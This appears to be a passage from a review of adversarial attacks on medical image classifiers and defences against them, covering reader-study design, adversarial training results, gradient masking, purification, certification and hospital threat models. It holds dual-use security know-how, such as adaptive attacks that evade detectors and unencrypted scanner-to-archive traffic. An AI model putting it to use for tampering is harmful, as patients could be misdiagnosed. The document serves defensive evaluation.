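Reader studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers try to calculate whether an altered image is medically plausible. *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging* (Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) uses radiomic features, which are numbers that describe an image's brightness, texture and structure. The Fréchet radiomic distance (FRD) compares these features much as FID compares features from a network trained on photographs.

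A Fréchet distance d treats each set of features as a bell-shaped distribution. In its standard form,

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ hold the average features of the two sets. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula becomes

d² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

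where σ is the standard deviation. The distance is zero when both sets have the same average and spread.

Mahmoud and colleagues searched for changes that mislead a classifier while keeping FRD low. They expressed each image as a sum of cosine waves, as JPEG compression does, and then changed the strength of those waves. Their search method, particle swarm optimisation, needs no gradients. It tests many candidate changes at once and moves each one towards the best solutions found so far. Because the search optimises both goals, it maps the trade-off between them instead of returning a single best image. When the researchers required an FRD of 0.05 or less, successful attacks became much rarer, and changes that preserved the radiomic features consistently failed to shift the classifier's output meaningfully.

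Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that radiomic realism sets an intrinsic limit on attacks. Their failed search is weak evidence for this, because a search without gradients can miss changes that a white-box attack would find. Huang and colleagues' One Pixel Attack, for example, missed many errors that they could cause just by setting a pixel to black. A stronger test would use gradients, by adding an FRD penalty to PGD or Prompt2Perturb. It would also be informative to calculate FRD for Sun and colleagues' PGD images, because changes of at most five grey levels made an undefended classifier miss every cancer.

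Even a reliable limit on FRD would not guarantee that each patient's scan keeps its diagnosis. Suppose an attack makes 100 smooth benign lesions irregular and smooths the margins of 100 irregular cancers. The average and spread of the margin features could stay almost the same, giving a distance near zero, even though all 200 lesions would now have margins typical of the wrong diagnosis. Comparing each scan with its original would avoid this cancellation, but researchers would still need radiologists to establish how large a change in the features alters a diagnosis.

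### A reader study for breast ultrasound

An adequate study would compare each doctor's reading of an altered scan with the same doctor's reading of the original. It could use about 200 lesions from BUS-BRA, where biopsy confirmed every tumour, with one image per patient and similar numbers of benign and malignant cases. It would pick these at random from scans that the classifier got right before Prompt2Perturb altered them and wrong afterwards. Each doctor would see four versions of every scan, all shrunk to the same size so that lost resolution could not explain a changed diagnosis.

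| Version | What a changed reading would reflect |
|---|---|
| The original, shown again | The reader's own inconsistency |
| A reconstruction with the text encoder unchanged | That inconsistency, plus the effect of compression, noise and decoding |
| The Prompt2Perturb image | All of these, plus the effect of the learned text |
| A PGD image | The reader's inconsistency, plus the effect of pixel changes |

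The unattacked reconstruction should use the same timestep and noise as the Prompt2Perturb image, so that only the text differs between them. PGD should use the smallest perturbation budget that fools the classifier.

Readers would see the original and altered versions of each image several weeks apart, in random order, without knowing which was which. Seeing them side by side would encourage readers to give both the same diagnosis. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, but the researchers blurred each exam by a different amount for each reader so that nobody could remember it from an earlier, sharper version. In a study of label preservation, this design could make differences between doctors look like effects of the attack. Having the same doctor read both versions avoids this, provided the gap is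 long enough for the doctor to forget the first.

Including the first reading of the original, this design needs 1,000 readings per doctor. That is a heavy workload, but each reading covers a single image. In *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, 14 readers each read 740 mammography exams, all with several images. The researchers shuffled the exams and treated the first 20 as practice, which would also suit an ultrasound study. Zhou and colleagues' readers differed so widely that one or two doctors would not be enough. Five to ten, including some still in training, would better show how much doctors differ.

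For each scan, the readers would record the lesion's shape, margin, orientation and internal texture, and then choose a BI-RADS category. The main outcome would be whether the attack moves the lesion between category 3, which usually leads to follow-up imaging, and category 4, which usually leads to a biopsy. Category 4 covers such a wide range of suspicion that a large change can stay within it, so the readers would also estimate the probability of cancer from 0% to 100%. The recorded features would help explain a change in category, for example by showing that the attack had made a smooth margin look irregular.

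If readers changed their biopsy recommendation on 10% of the repeated originals, 12% of the unattacked reconstructions and 20% of the Prompt2Perturb images, the full attack would add 10 percentage points to the rate of changed recommendations, with 2 from reconstruction and 8 from the learned text. With 200 lesions and a single reader, the margin of error for the 10-point difference would be about 7 points, assuming independent readings. A study of that size could detect the overall effect but would be far too imprecise to measure the 2 points from reconstruction.

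The researchers could then recalculate the attack's success rate, counting an image only if the classifier changed its answer and most readers kept theirs. They should report missed cancers and false alarms separately, since an attack might preserve the appearance of benign lesions but smooth away the irregular margins of cancers. Each reader's diagnosis of an altered scan should be compared with their diagnosis of the original instead of the biopsy result, because a doctor who misdiagnoses both scans the same way has seen no relevant change.

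Researchers should ask readers about tampering only after they have finished all their diagnoses, because a reader looking for fakes may examine a lesion differently from one looking for cancer. In the study Tordjman describes, most radiologists did not notice the synthetic X-rays until someone told them.

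## Tests of defences

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. Researchers have tried it on breast ultrasound against pixel-space attacks and on chest X-rays against a text-guided diffusion attack. Other defences don't change the classifier's parameters, but either clean the image before it is classified or reject it.

### Training as a min-max problem

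Ordinary training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E is the average over the training images, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, that searches for the change δ that gives the highest loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the image the attack produces. The two steps must alternate because each parameter update makes earlier attacks out of date. With a ten-step PGD attack, each update takes eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

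Adversarial training requires the network to give the same answer for every image within ε of a scan, which is harder than classifying the scan alone correctly. Sun and colleagues argue that small medical datasets have too few images for the network to learn a smooth boundary that keeps both a scan and its worst-case altered version on the correct side. A large network can also memorise the attacked training images and gain little robustness on new ones. *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (Hao, Arefan and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which adversarial training on limited data worsened results under attack.

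### MIRST-DM on breast ultrasound

Sun and colleagues compared several forms of adversarial training on their 1,190 breast scans, starting each time from a ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR. Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images. TRADES uses clean images and penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked version. Robust self-training (RST), in the form they used, adds the loss on the clean image to the loss on the attacked one.

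Their own method, MIRST-DM, changes RST in two ways. It replaces the single attacked image with four, taken from successive steps of one PGD attack:

L = J(x) + β₁J(x̄₁) + β₂J(x̄₂) + β₃J(x̄₃) + β₄J(x̄₄).

The weights β are 0.34, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.16, so the mildest version has the most weight. Sun and colleagues wanted to expose the network to the gradual transition from a clean scan to a strongly attacked one.

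The other change is the drop-max layer, which replaces the first max-pooling layer. Max pooling, which many networks use to shrink their internal maps, keeps the largest value in each small window. Sun and colleagues considered that value the most sensitive to an attack, so drop-max keeps the second largest. From a window with the values 9, 5, 4 and 3, it passes on 5 instead of 9.

The table gives F1 with the budget of 5/255.

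| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.831 | 0.231 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.489 | 0.253 | 0.096 | 0.479 |
| TRADES | 0.822 | 0.576 | 0.366 | 0.458 |
| RST | 0.802 | 0.620 | 0.425 | 0.467 |
| RST with drop-max | 0.825 | 0.641 | 0.580 | 0.740 |
| MIRST (four attacked images) | 0.830 | 0.640 | 0.544 | 0.512 |
| MIRST-DM | 0.823 | 0.655 | 0.586 | 0.734 |

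MIRST-DM performed almost as well on clean scans as the undefended classifier and kept much of its performance under attack. Most of the benefit came from the drop-max layer, since RST with that layer did nearly as well as the full method. Plain adversarial training failed even on clean scans. For comparison, labelling every scan malignant would give an F1 of 0.56 on these images, 39% of which are malignant.

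By that standard, the PGD result is also modest, because 0.586 is barely higher than 0.56. MIRST-DM found 59% of the cancers under PGD, compared with 80% on clean scans. Its F1 and sensitivity imply about 190 false alarms among the 726 benign images. This performance is much better than that of a network that found no cancers under the same attack, but it is still too poor for clinical use.

### Signs of gradient masking

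The Carlini-Wagner attack did less harm to MIRST-DM than FGSM did, with an F1 of 0.734 compared with 0.655. With the same budget, an iterative attack should normally do at least as much damage as a single-step one. When it does less, the cause may be gradient masking, in which the defence obscures useful gradients but small changes to the image can still cause errors. This makes a network look robust only to attacks that follow those gradients.

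The weakness of the Carlini-Wagner attack may explain part of these results, but it can't explain all of them. As in the test without a defence, the attack took too few steps to use more than about half of the budget, while FGSM used all of it. But the same short attack lowered the F1 of plain RST to 0.467, far below the 0.620 under FGSM. Adding the drop-max layer to RST then raised F1 by 0.273 under Carlini-Wagner but by only 0.021 under FGSM.

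The layer's design could cause masking. In the window with 9, 5, 4 and 3, the gradient passes only through the 5. If the attack raises the 5 to 10, the second-largest value becomes 9, and raising the 10 further has no effect. To raise the second-largest value above 9, the attack has to raise two values together, but the gradient at each step passes through only one. This could be real robustness, because changing two values is harder than changing one, or it could be an obstacle that a better-designed attack would avoid.

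An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could settle this. It might calculate gradients as if the layer averaged the two largest values, so that it targeted both, while still checking success on the real network. It should also take more steps, because the PGD attack on MIRST-DM took 20 steps of 0.001, and a pixel could reach the limit only if all 20 went in the same direction.

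AutoAttack would also help. It adjusts its own step sizes and includes a random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking cannot affect that part. One of its standard losses needs at least three classes, so a two-class breast classifier requires a modified version. If F1 fell well below 0.586, the original results overestimated the defence. Sun and colleagues ran neither test. Overestimated defences are common enough that *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) cites them as a reason to prefer mathematical guarantees.

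### ARFL on mammograms

Hao and colleagues tested adversarial training on two sets of mammograms. One, from an unnamed institution, has the same numbers of images and patients as the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues. The other is the public Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), with 5,202 images from 1,775 patients. They fine-tuned VGG16, a standard network pretrained on photographs, and used PGD attacks for training and testing. Their method, adversarially robust feature learning (ARFL), trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images and adds a term to the loss. The table gives AUROC.

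| Training | Institution, clean | Institution, attacked | CMMD, clean | CMMD, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Equal mix | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Equal mix with ARFL | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| MIRST | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.644 | 0.648 |

ARFL nearly removed the performance gap between clean and attacked images on both datasets. On CMMD, however, the equal mix without ARFL achieved almost all of this reduction. On the institution's images, ARFL raised the AUROC on attacked images by 0.082, but results for the equal mix alone had a standard deviation of 0.094 across the five folds.

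The extra term should reward internal features that correlate with the diagnosis:

L_robust = −average of sigmoid( |f_ij · y| ).

Here f_ij is the value at one position of the network's last feature map, and the label y is +1 or −1. Multiplying by ±1 doesn't change an absolute value, so |f_ij · y| equals |f_ij| and the term doesn't depend on the label. As printed, it rewards strong responses whether they are positive or negative. It may still help training, but not for the reason given.

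The test attack was also extremely weak. Hao and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.01 but attacked with 0.0001, to keep the changes invisible. On a 0-to-1 scale, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one 8-bit grey level, so saving the image in 8-bit format would round the change away. Sun and colleagues allowed a change almost 200 times as large. The attack still lowered the undefended model's AUROC on CMMD to 0.415, which suggests that the scores of cancers and benign cases were very close together. The results show little about how ARFL would perform under an ordinary PGD attack.

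### RTDA on three types of image

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* presents a method called RTDA, which also prepares the network for ordinary changes such as higher contrast. Its loss is

L = CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · JSD( f(x), f(g(x)), f(x + δ) ).

CE is the cross-entropy on the attacked image, and g(x) is a copy of the scan with ordinary changes. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much the network's three sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The constant λ sets the weight of the JSD term.

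The experiments covered 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from 195 lung ultrasound videos. The X-ray and ultrasound classifiers labelled images as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal, so the ultrasound results do not involve breast lesions. All tests used 20-step PGD.

| Images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | No loss from adversarial training | Plain adversarial training 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA at larger budgets |
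| Mammograms | No loss with RTDA | RTDA ahead of all other methods up to a budget of 8, then below 40% |
| Lung ultrasound | Small loss with RTDA | RTDA above 70% at the largest budget; a similar method, RobustAugMix, at about 30% |

On ultrasound, RTDA never beat plain adversarial training under attack. Plain adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean ultrasound frames but not on clean X-rays. The paper does not state whether all frames of a video were kept on the same side of the split. If they were not, leakage probably inflates accuracy on both clean and attacked frames.

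The budgets probably limit the overall distance rather than the change to each pixel, since the paper gives this as the common choice. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 mammogram, a distance of 8 changes each pixel by 8/1024, or 2 grey levels. The mammogram classifier may therefore have seemed hard to attack partly because a budget that sounds large allows only a small change per pixel.

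### Defences against the diffusion attack

Pal and colleagues tested three defences against their text-guided diffusion attack: Gaussian smoothing, which blurs the X-ray slightly; JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; and adversarial training. For adversarial training, they added attacked X-rays with their original labels to the training set and retrained the classifier. The undefended AUROC values match those of their EfficientNet classifier for 15 findings, which had an AUROC of 0.799 on clean images.

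| Defence | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Text-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 0.444 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 0.536 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0.458 |
| JPEG compression | 0.525 | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| Adversarial training, 50% attacked images | 0.568 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.494 |
| Adversarial training, 75% attacked images | 0.581 | 0.599 | 0.599 | 0.536 |

The best defence recovered 26% of the AUROC lost to the diffusion attack, but the classifier was still only slightly better than chance. JPEG compression recovered 6% and smoothing 4%.

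The table in Pal and colleagues' paper gives little support to their suggestion that diffusion-made changes are harder to remove than pixel noise because they form coherent structures. Smoothing raised AUROC by 0.014 under the diffusion attack, 0.013 under FGSM and 0.004 under Carlini-Wagner. The strongest adversarial training raised it by 0.092 under the diffusion attack and 0.091 under Carlini-Wagner. The diffusion attack remained the most damaging mainly because AUROC under it was the lowest before any defence was added.

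The methods section describes only the retraining, so it is also unclear whether the attack was rerun on the retrained classifier. If the test reused images made against the original classifier, the 0.536 measures how well old attacks transfer to a new network, and an attacker with access to that network would probably do more damage. The paper also gives no AUROC for the defended classifiers on unaltered X-rays, so the defences may have lowered accuracy on them.

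If the training images resembled those the clinician assessed in the experiment with 15 findings, about a quarter of the attacked training images may also have had labels that no longer matched what they showed.

Rerunning the attack throughout training would take about 129 days on one graphics card at the speed Medghalchi and colleagues measured for Prompt2Perturb. This estimate assumes fresh attacks on four fifths of BUSI in each of 100 passes through the data, the number of passes Sun and colleagues used. Attacking only some images, or using fewer iterations per attack, would take less time but would also weaken the training.

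Training on a fixed set of generated images also risks label leakage, in which the altered images give away their labels. AuntMinnie's *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks* describes an experiment by Hao, Wu and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, who trained a classifier on mammograms altered by GANs. Its AUROC was 0.999 on altered images but 0.412 on clean ones. A classifier without this training scored 0.461 on altered images and 0.668 on clean ones. The researchers attributed the result to label leakage. Presumably, the GANs left traces that differed between the two classes, and the classifier learned those instead of signs of cancer. A modified training method brought the AUROC to 0.637 on altered images and 0.630 on clean ones.

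Prompt2Perturb could leak labels in the same way because its starting prompt includes the scan's correct class. If the word "malignant" leaves a trace in the altered scans, a classifier trained on them could use that trace as a shortcut. Testing the classifier on clean scans and on images from a different attack would show whether it does.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the classifier. In DiffPure, by Nie, Guo and colleagues, a diffusion model adds a little noise to cover the attacker's small changes, then removes the noise, which should rebuild a clean image. The classifier doesn't need retraining. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, point out that the purifier's training does not depend on any particular attack, so it may work better against new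 attacks than adversarial training does.

*LightPure* (2024) gives the usual amount of noise as 7.5% to 15% of the full diffusion process. With a common noise schedule for pixel-based models, this noise has a standard deviation of about 32 to 66 grey levels, many times larger than a PGD attack of 5 levels.

The same noise covers speckle and faint lesion margins, which the model then has to replace with estimates. Pei, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Divide and Conquer* (2025) that treating every pixel alike damages parts of the image that the attack never changed and can cause wrong predictions. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) similarly concludes that existing methods remove too much of an image's content. Dong and colleagues note that the risk is greater in medicine because the diagnosis often depends on a few pixels.

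Purification also looks weaker when the attacker knows about it. *ADBM* (2024) reports a test of DiffPure on 512 small photographs using an adaptive PGD attack. The attack followed the gradient through the whole purification process and averaged it over many random noise samples. With 100 denoising steps, accuracy was 90% on clean photographs and 46% under attack. According to *LightPure*, purification is usually less effective than adversarial training against adaptive attacks.

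Images made by a diffusion model might survive purification because they already resemble what such a model produces. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes existing purifiers as performing poorly against unrestricted adversarial examples, which have no fixed limit on pixel changes. Prompt2Perturb belongs to this class of attacks. Wang and Cullina tested diffusion-made edits on photographs and found that they stayed substantially effective against common preprocessing defences and adversarially trained networks.

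Whether Prompt2Perturb's changes would survive added noise and denoising depends on their form. Suppose an attack brightens a 50 × 50 patch by 10 grey levels. Noise of 66 levels hides the change at any one pixel, but averaged over the patch's 2,500 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 1.3 levels. The brighter patch is therefore still clear, and a denoiser would probably keep it. A fine pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel looks much more like noise, so it is easier to remove. It is unclear which kind of change Prompt2Perturb mostly makes.

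There are also reasons to expect purification to work. A purifier with a neutral prompt, or none, would not receive Prompt2Perturb's unusual text embedding, so it might not repeat the denoising errors that the embedding causes. The attack's final image also often lies just across the decision boundary, so a small random change might restore the correct label.

Several groups have applied purification to medical images. *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023) uses a diffusion model to clean tuberculosis X-rays, and *Purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* uses a GAN on several medical datasets. Simpler filters had mixed results in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*. There seems to be no published test of purification on breast scans altered by Prompt2Perturb. Such a test should also purify unaltered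 scans, to measure how many correct diagnoses the cleaning changes.

### Detectors and uncertain cases

A detector is a second classifier trained to separate attacked images from clean ones. Dong and colleagues point out that it does not supply the right diagnosis, so someone still has to read the flagged scans. *MedFedPure* (2025) combines detection with cleaning. An autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input, flags suspicious scans, and a diffusion model purifies only those, so clean scans that pass the detector keep all their detail.

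The detectors that performed well in Ma and colleagues' tests faced attacks that were not designed to evade them. An adaptive attacker would add the detector's score to the loss and search for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* makes the related point that a detector gives no protection against the changes it misses.

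False alarms matter because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans are altered, and a detector catches 95% of these while flagging 2% of the clean ones. It would flag about 200 clean scans and 9 or 10 altered ones, so fewer than 5% of its warnings would be correct. Image signing, by contrast, can reveal a change to a stored scan without recognising the attack.

A classifier can also abstain when it is uncertain and pass the scan to a doctor. In the earlier linear example, a scan had a malignancy probability of 0.60, and each grey level of coordinated change moved the score by about 0.20. The attacker needed a change of about 2 grey levels to push the probability below 0.5. If the classifier abstains at probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, the attacker needs more than 6 levels to get a confident "benign". But the original scan also falls in this range, so a doctor would have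 to read it even without an attack.

Abstention protects less well against attacks that aim for confident errors, as Prompt2Perturb does, and an attacker could easily keep only candidates outside the abstention range. Developers should count confident errors and referrals separately, because an attack that sends every scan to a doctor makes the classifier useless without producing a wrong diagnosis.

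### What a certificate guarantees

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that no attack can break within a stated distance. It adds random noise η to many copies of a scan, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ),  where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The base classifier is f, g is the smoothed one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel. If p_A is a lower limit on the probability of the most common class, and p_B an upper limit on that of any other, the answer of g stays the same for every change shorter than

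R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. R is an overall distance, not a limit per pixel.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. An attack that changes each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 scan by 5/255 moves the scan a distance of 224 × 5/255 = 4.39, almost 14 times the radius. A distance of 0.32 spread evenly over all pixels changes each one by only about a third of a grey level.

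More noise increases the radius, but reaching 4.39 would take an impractical amount. *PromptSmooth*, by Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit on p_A is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. For a radius of 4.39, σ would have to be about 1.37, or 350 grey levels. That is more than the full range from black to white and would make any lesion unrecognisable.

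Hussein and colleagues tried to make certificates more useful for medical models that connect images with text. These models usually do badly on noisy images, and retraining them takes many images and a lot of computation. Their method, PromptSmooth, leaves the model unchanged and learns a few numbers in its text input that improve its answers under noise. Prompt2Perturb also learns text input, but for the image generator rather than the classifier. Hussein and colleagues tested PromptSmooth on chest X-rays and tissue images but not on ultrasound.

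Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. In the table, the accuracy without that requirement is in brackets.

| Task | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays, two classes | 69.0% (69.4%) | 68.4% (69.4%) | 52.8% (53.0%) | 52.6% (53.0%) |
| Pneumonia X-rays, three classes | 40.8% (42.4%) | 35.8% (42.4%) | 33.4% (34.6%) | 32.0% (34.6%) |

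At a radius of 0.5, both classifiers were close to the accuracy of guessing, so the small gap between the two figures in those cells does not show that the defence worked well. A certificate guarantees only that a classifier's answer will stay the same, whether or not it is right. For example, a classifier that labels every image "normal" is certified at any distance, because nothing can change its answer.

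Certified defences cover diffusion attacks, since their guarantee does not depend on how the image was changed. But Prompt2Perturb images probably lie far outside a certified radius of 0.32, because Stable Diffusion's compression alone is likely to change a scan by more than a third of a grey level per pixel.

Certification now takes less computation than it did. PromptSmooth took 1.9 seconds to certify an image, while an earlier method that used a diffusion model took 4 minutes 40 seconds. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of noisy copies is enough, with little loss. But using fewer copies lowers the largest possible radius. At σ = 0.25 and the same 0.1% risk, it falls from 0.80 with 10,000 copies to about 0.38 with 100.

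### How to test a defence

A developer should first test a defence on clean scans, because a defence that makes the classifier miss more cancers in daily use may do more harm than the rare attack it prevents. The test should include patients from another hospital, and the developer should report sensitivity and false alarms separately, with and without the defence.

The developer should then rerun every attack on the complete defended system. If the system cleans its input or adds random noise, the attack has to calculate gradients through that step and average them over several random draws. Some results would show that the attacks are too weak or that the defence masks gradients:

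| Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD with the same budget | FGSM causes more errors |
| PGD with 20, 100 and 500 steps | Errors keep increasing with more steps |
| PGD and a search without gradients | The search causes more errors |
| A direct attack and images transferred from an undefended network | The transferred images cause more errors |
| Budgets from 1/255 up to 128/255 | The classifier still gets most scans right at the top |

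The last comparison works because a budget of 128/255 lets an attacker turn every scan the same uniform grey, which leaves nothing to diagnose. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) presents a model that answers questions about medical images and evaluates it with both attacks and smoothing certificates. Using both is sensible because attacks expose existing errors and certificates rule out errors on inputs close to the ones tested.

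The test should also include an attack that was not used to build the defence. A network trained against PGD should be tested with Prompt2Perturb, and one trained on diffusion-made scans should be tested with PGD. For Prompt2Perturb, the developer should also run the reconstruction with the text encoder unchanged, since the defence may fail on any reconstructed scan, even without an attack. Radiologists should check a sample of the altered images to see whether the diagnosis is still the same.

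Finally, a separate group with full access to the code and parameters should try to break the defence. Developers tend to stop testing once their own attacks fail, and a bug in the attack code can easily make a classifier look robust.

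## What is known from hospitals, approved devices and regulation

The experiments described so far gave the attacker the exact image that a classifier receives. In a hospital, an attacker would have to get access to a patient's scan and alter it before the software analysed it. Researchers have shown that a hospital network can allow this, but there is little evidence about whether anyone has used such access to fool diagnostic software.

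### From the scanner to the report

A sonographer examines the breast live on the scanner's screen, freezes the useful views and saves them. The scanner sends them over the hospital network in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). The PACS stores the images and sends them to radiologists' workstations. The radiologist's report goes into a radiology information system, which also tracks scan orders. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes this layout for CT and MRI, and ultrasound scanners usually connect to the same kind of archive. Classification software may run on the scanner, on a hospital server that receives copies of the images, or on a supplier's cloud service.

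| Stage | What someone could alter | Access this presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Image settings or saved images | Control of the scanner |
| Hospital network | Images on their way to the archive | A position inside the network, and traffic without effective encryption |
| Archive | Any stored image | Permission to replace files, or a security flaw that gives it |
| AI software | Its copy of the image, its settings or its answer | Control of the server or cloud service |
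| Workstation | The images one radiologist opens | Control of that computer |
| Report | The written findings | An account that can edit reports |

An attacker who controls the archive can access every patient's scans, instead of only those opened on one compromised workstation. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers that were reachable from the internet, although some of these may be well protected. They also cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of cyberattacks on healthcare to insiders, who may not need to break in.

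The published attacks on breast classifiers skip part of this route. Medghalchi and colleagues altered scans that they had already shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels, whereas an archive holds larger images. A change to the archived copy would have to survive the software's cropping, shrinking and brightness adjustment. If a doctor marks the lesion by hand, the crop also varies between readings. No experiment covered in the earlier sections tested Prompt2Perturb under these conditions, so its success rates probably overstate how well it would work on archived images.

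Prompt2Perturb took about three minutes per image, which is fast enough to attack a scan that waits overnight to be read but too slow if a radiologist opens it immediately.

### Simpler ways to cause harm

Someone who can replace a scan in the archive can often delete it, file it under the wrong patient or swap it for another patient's scan. None of this requires a copy of the classifier or any knowledge of machine learning. For someone who controls the AI server, it is even easier to change the classifier's answer from "malignant" to "benign" without altering the image.

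Changing a setting could also make the software miss cancers. Some products let a hospital choose the operating point, the probability at which the software calls a lesion malignant. If someone raised it from 0.5 to 0.8, the software would label every cancer with a score between those values benign, without any change to the images. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) that manufacturers explain how users can tell which operating point is active. This would help a hospital notice such a change.

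Most criminals who attack hospitals want money, and they have quicker ways to get it than fooling an image classifier. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. Ransomware locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays, so the victim has to know about the attack, whereas an adversarial example works only if it goes undetected.

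### Who would prefer a subtle change

A subtle change to an image is most useful to an attacker when software makes the decision and a person might check the image later. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) based their argument about fraud on this situation in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. US healthcare cost about $3.3 trillion in 2016, and one estimate put fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation before paying for some treatments. A dishonest clinic could then alter its images to get that confirmation.

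Their dermatology example is based on a real case in which a Florida dermatologist was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer had required software to confirm each diagnosis from a photograph, the dermatologist could have added an invisible pattern to each image to make the software indicate that surgery was necessary. He could also have made the fraud hard to prove by choosing borderline cases, since experts often disagree about them.

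An insurer might also alter mildly abnormal images to avoid paying for treatment, and a drug company might alter scans that measure whether tumours shrank in a trial. A favourable trial result can be very valuable, as Finlayson and colleagues cite a median revenue of $1.67 billion per cancer drug in the four years after approval.

Finlayson and colleagues argue that an insurer could catch a fraudster who submitted a picture of someone else's disease, because retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. The insurer could compare the new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for it in other claims. An image with a small adversarial change would pass both checks because it would still show the right patient.

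This reply is weaker for breast ultrasound, because the view changes with the probe's position and a saved image shows only a small slice of tissue. Two scans of the same breast would probably be harder to match than two photographs of the same retina. Swapping scans may therefore be practical for a fraudster, who would then have less need for an adversarial example.

Unneeded breast biopsies also leave evidence, because a pathologist examines the tissue. Suppose 30 of every 100 biopsies at a clinic normally find cancer. If the clinic adds 50 biopsies of healthy women, the share that find cancer falls from 30% to 20%, which an insurer could notice without looking at any scans. Fraud that depends on a false "benign" answer leaves no such evidence, but a clinic paid per procedure has little reason to want that answer.

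Finlayson and colleagues give hypothetical examples, and their argument depends on insurers or regulators relying on software without a careful human reading. They had some reason to expect this, because in April 2018 the FDA authorised the first image-reading program to make a diagnosis without a clinician's input, for diabetic eye disease. The fraud argument would become much stronger for breast ultrasound if an insurer began to treat a classifier's answer as proof.

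Mirsky and colleagues list further motives, from sabotaging research to forcing a politician out of office with a false cancer diagnosis. Most of these require a doctor to believe the altered scan, so the attacker would need to add or remove visible disease. An adversarial example that leaves the diagnosis unchanged would not work. The exception is ransom, where an attacker could alter a few scans and demand payment for revealing which ones. Even invisible changes might frighten a hospital into paying.

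### The tampered CT scans

The closest field evidence comes from Mirsky and colleagues, who tested whether someone could intercept scans inside a working hospital and, separately, whether radiologists would accept altered scans as real.

For the first test, with the hospital's permission, the researchers entered its radiology department and connected a device between a CT scanner and the archive. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images. The scanner sent the scan twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted, but the image data was readable both times. The supplier of the archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not turn on encryption because it was "not common practice". Another reason was that some old equipment cannot handle encryption.

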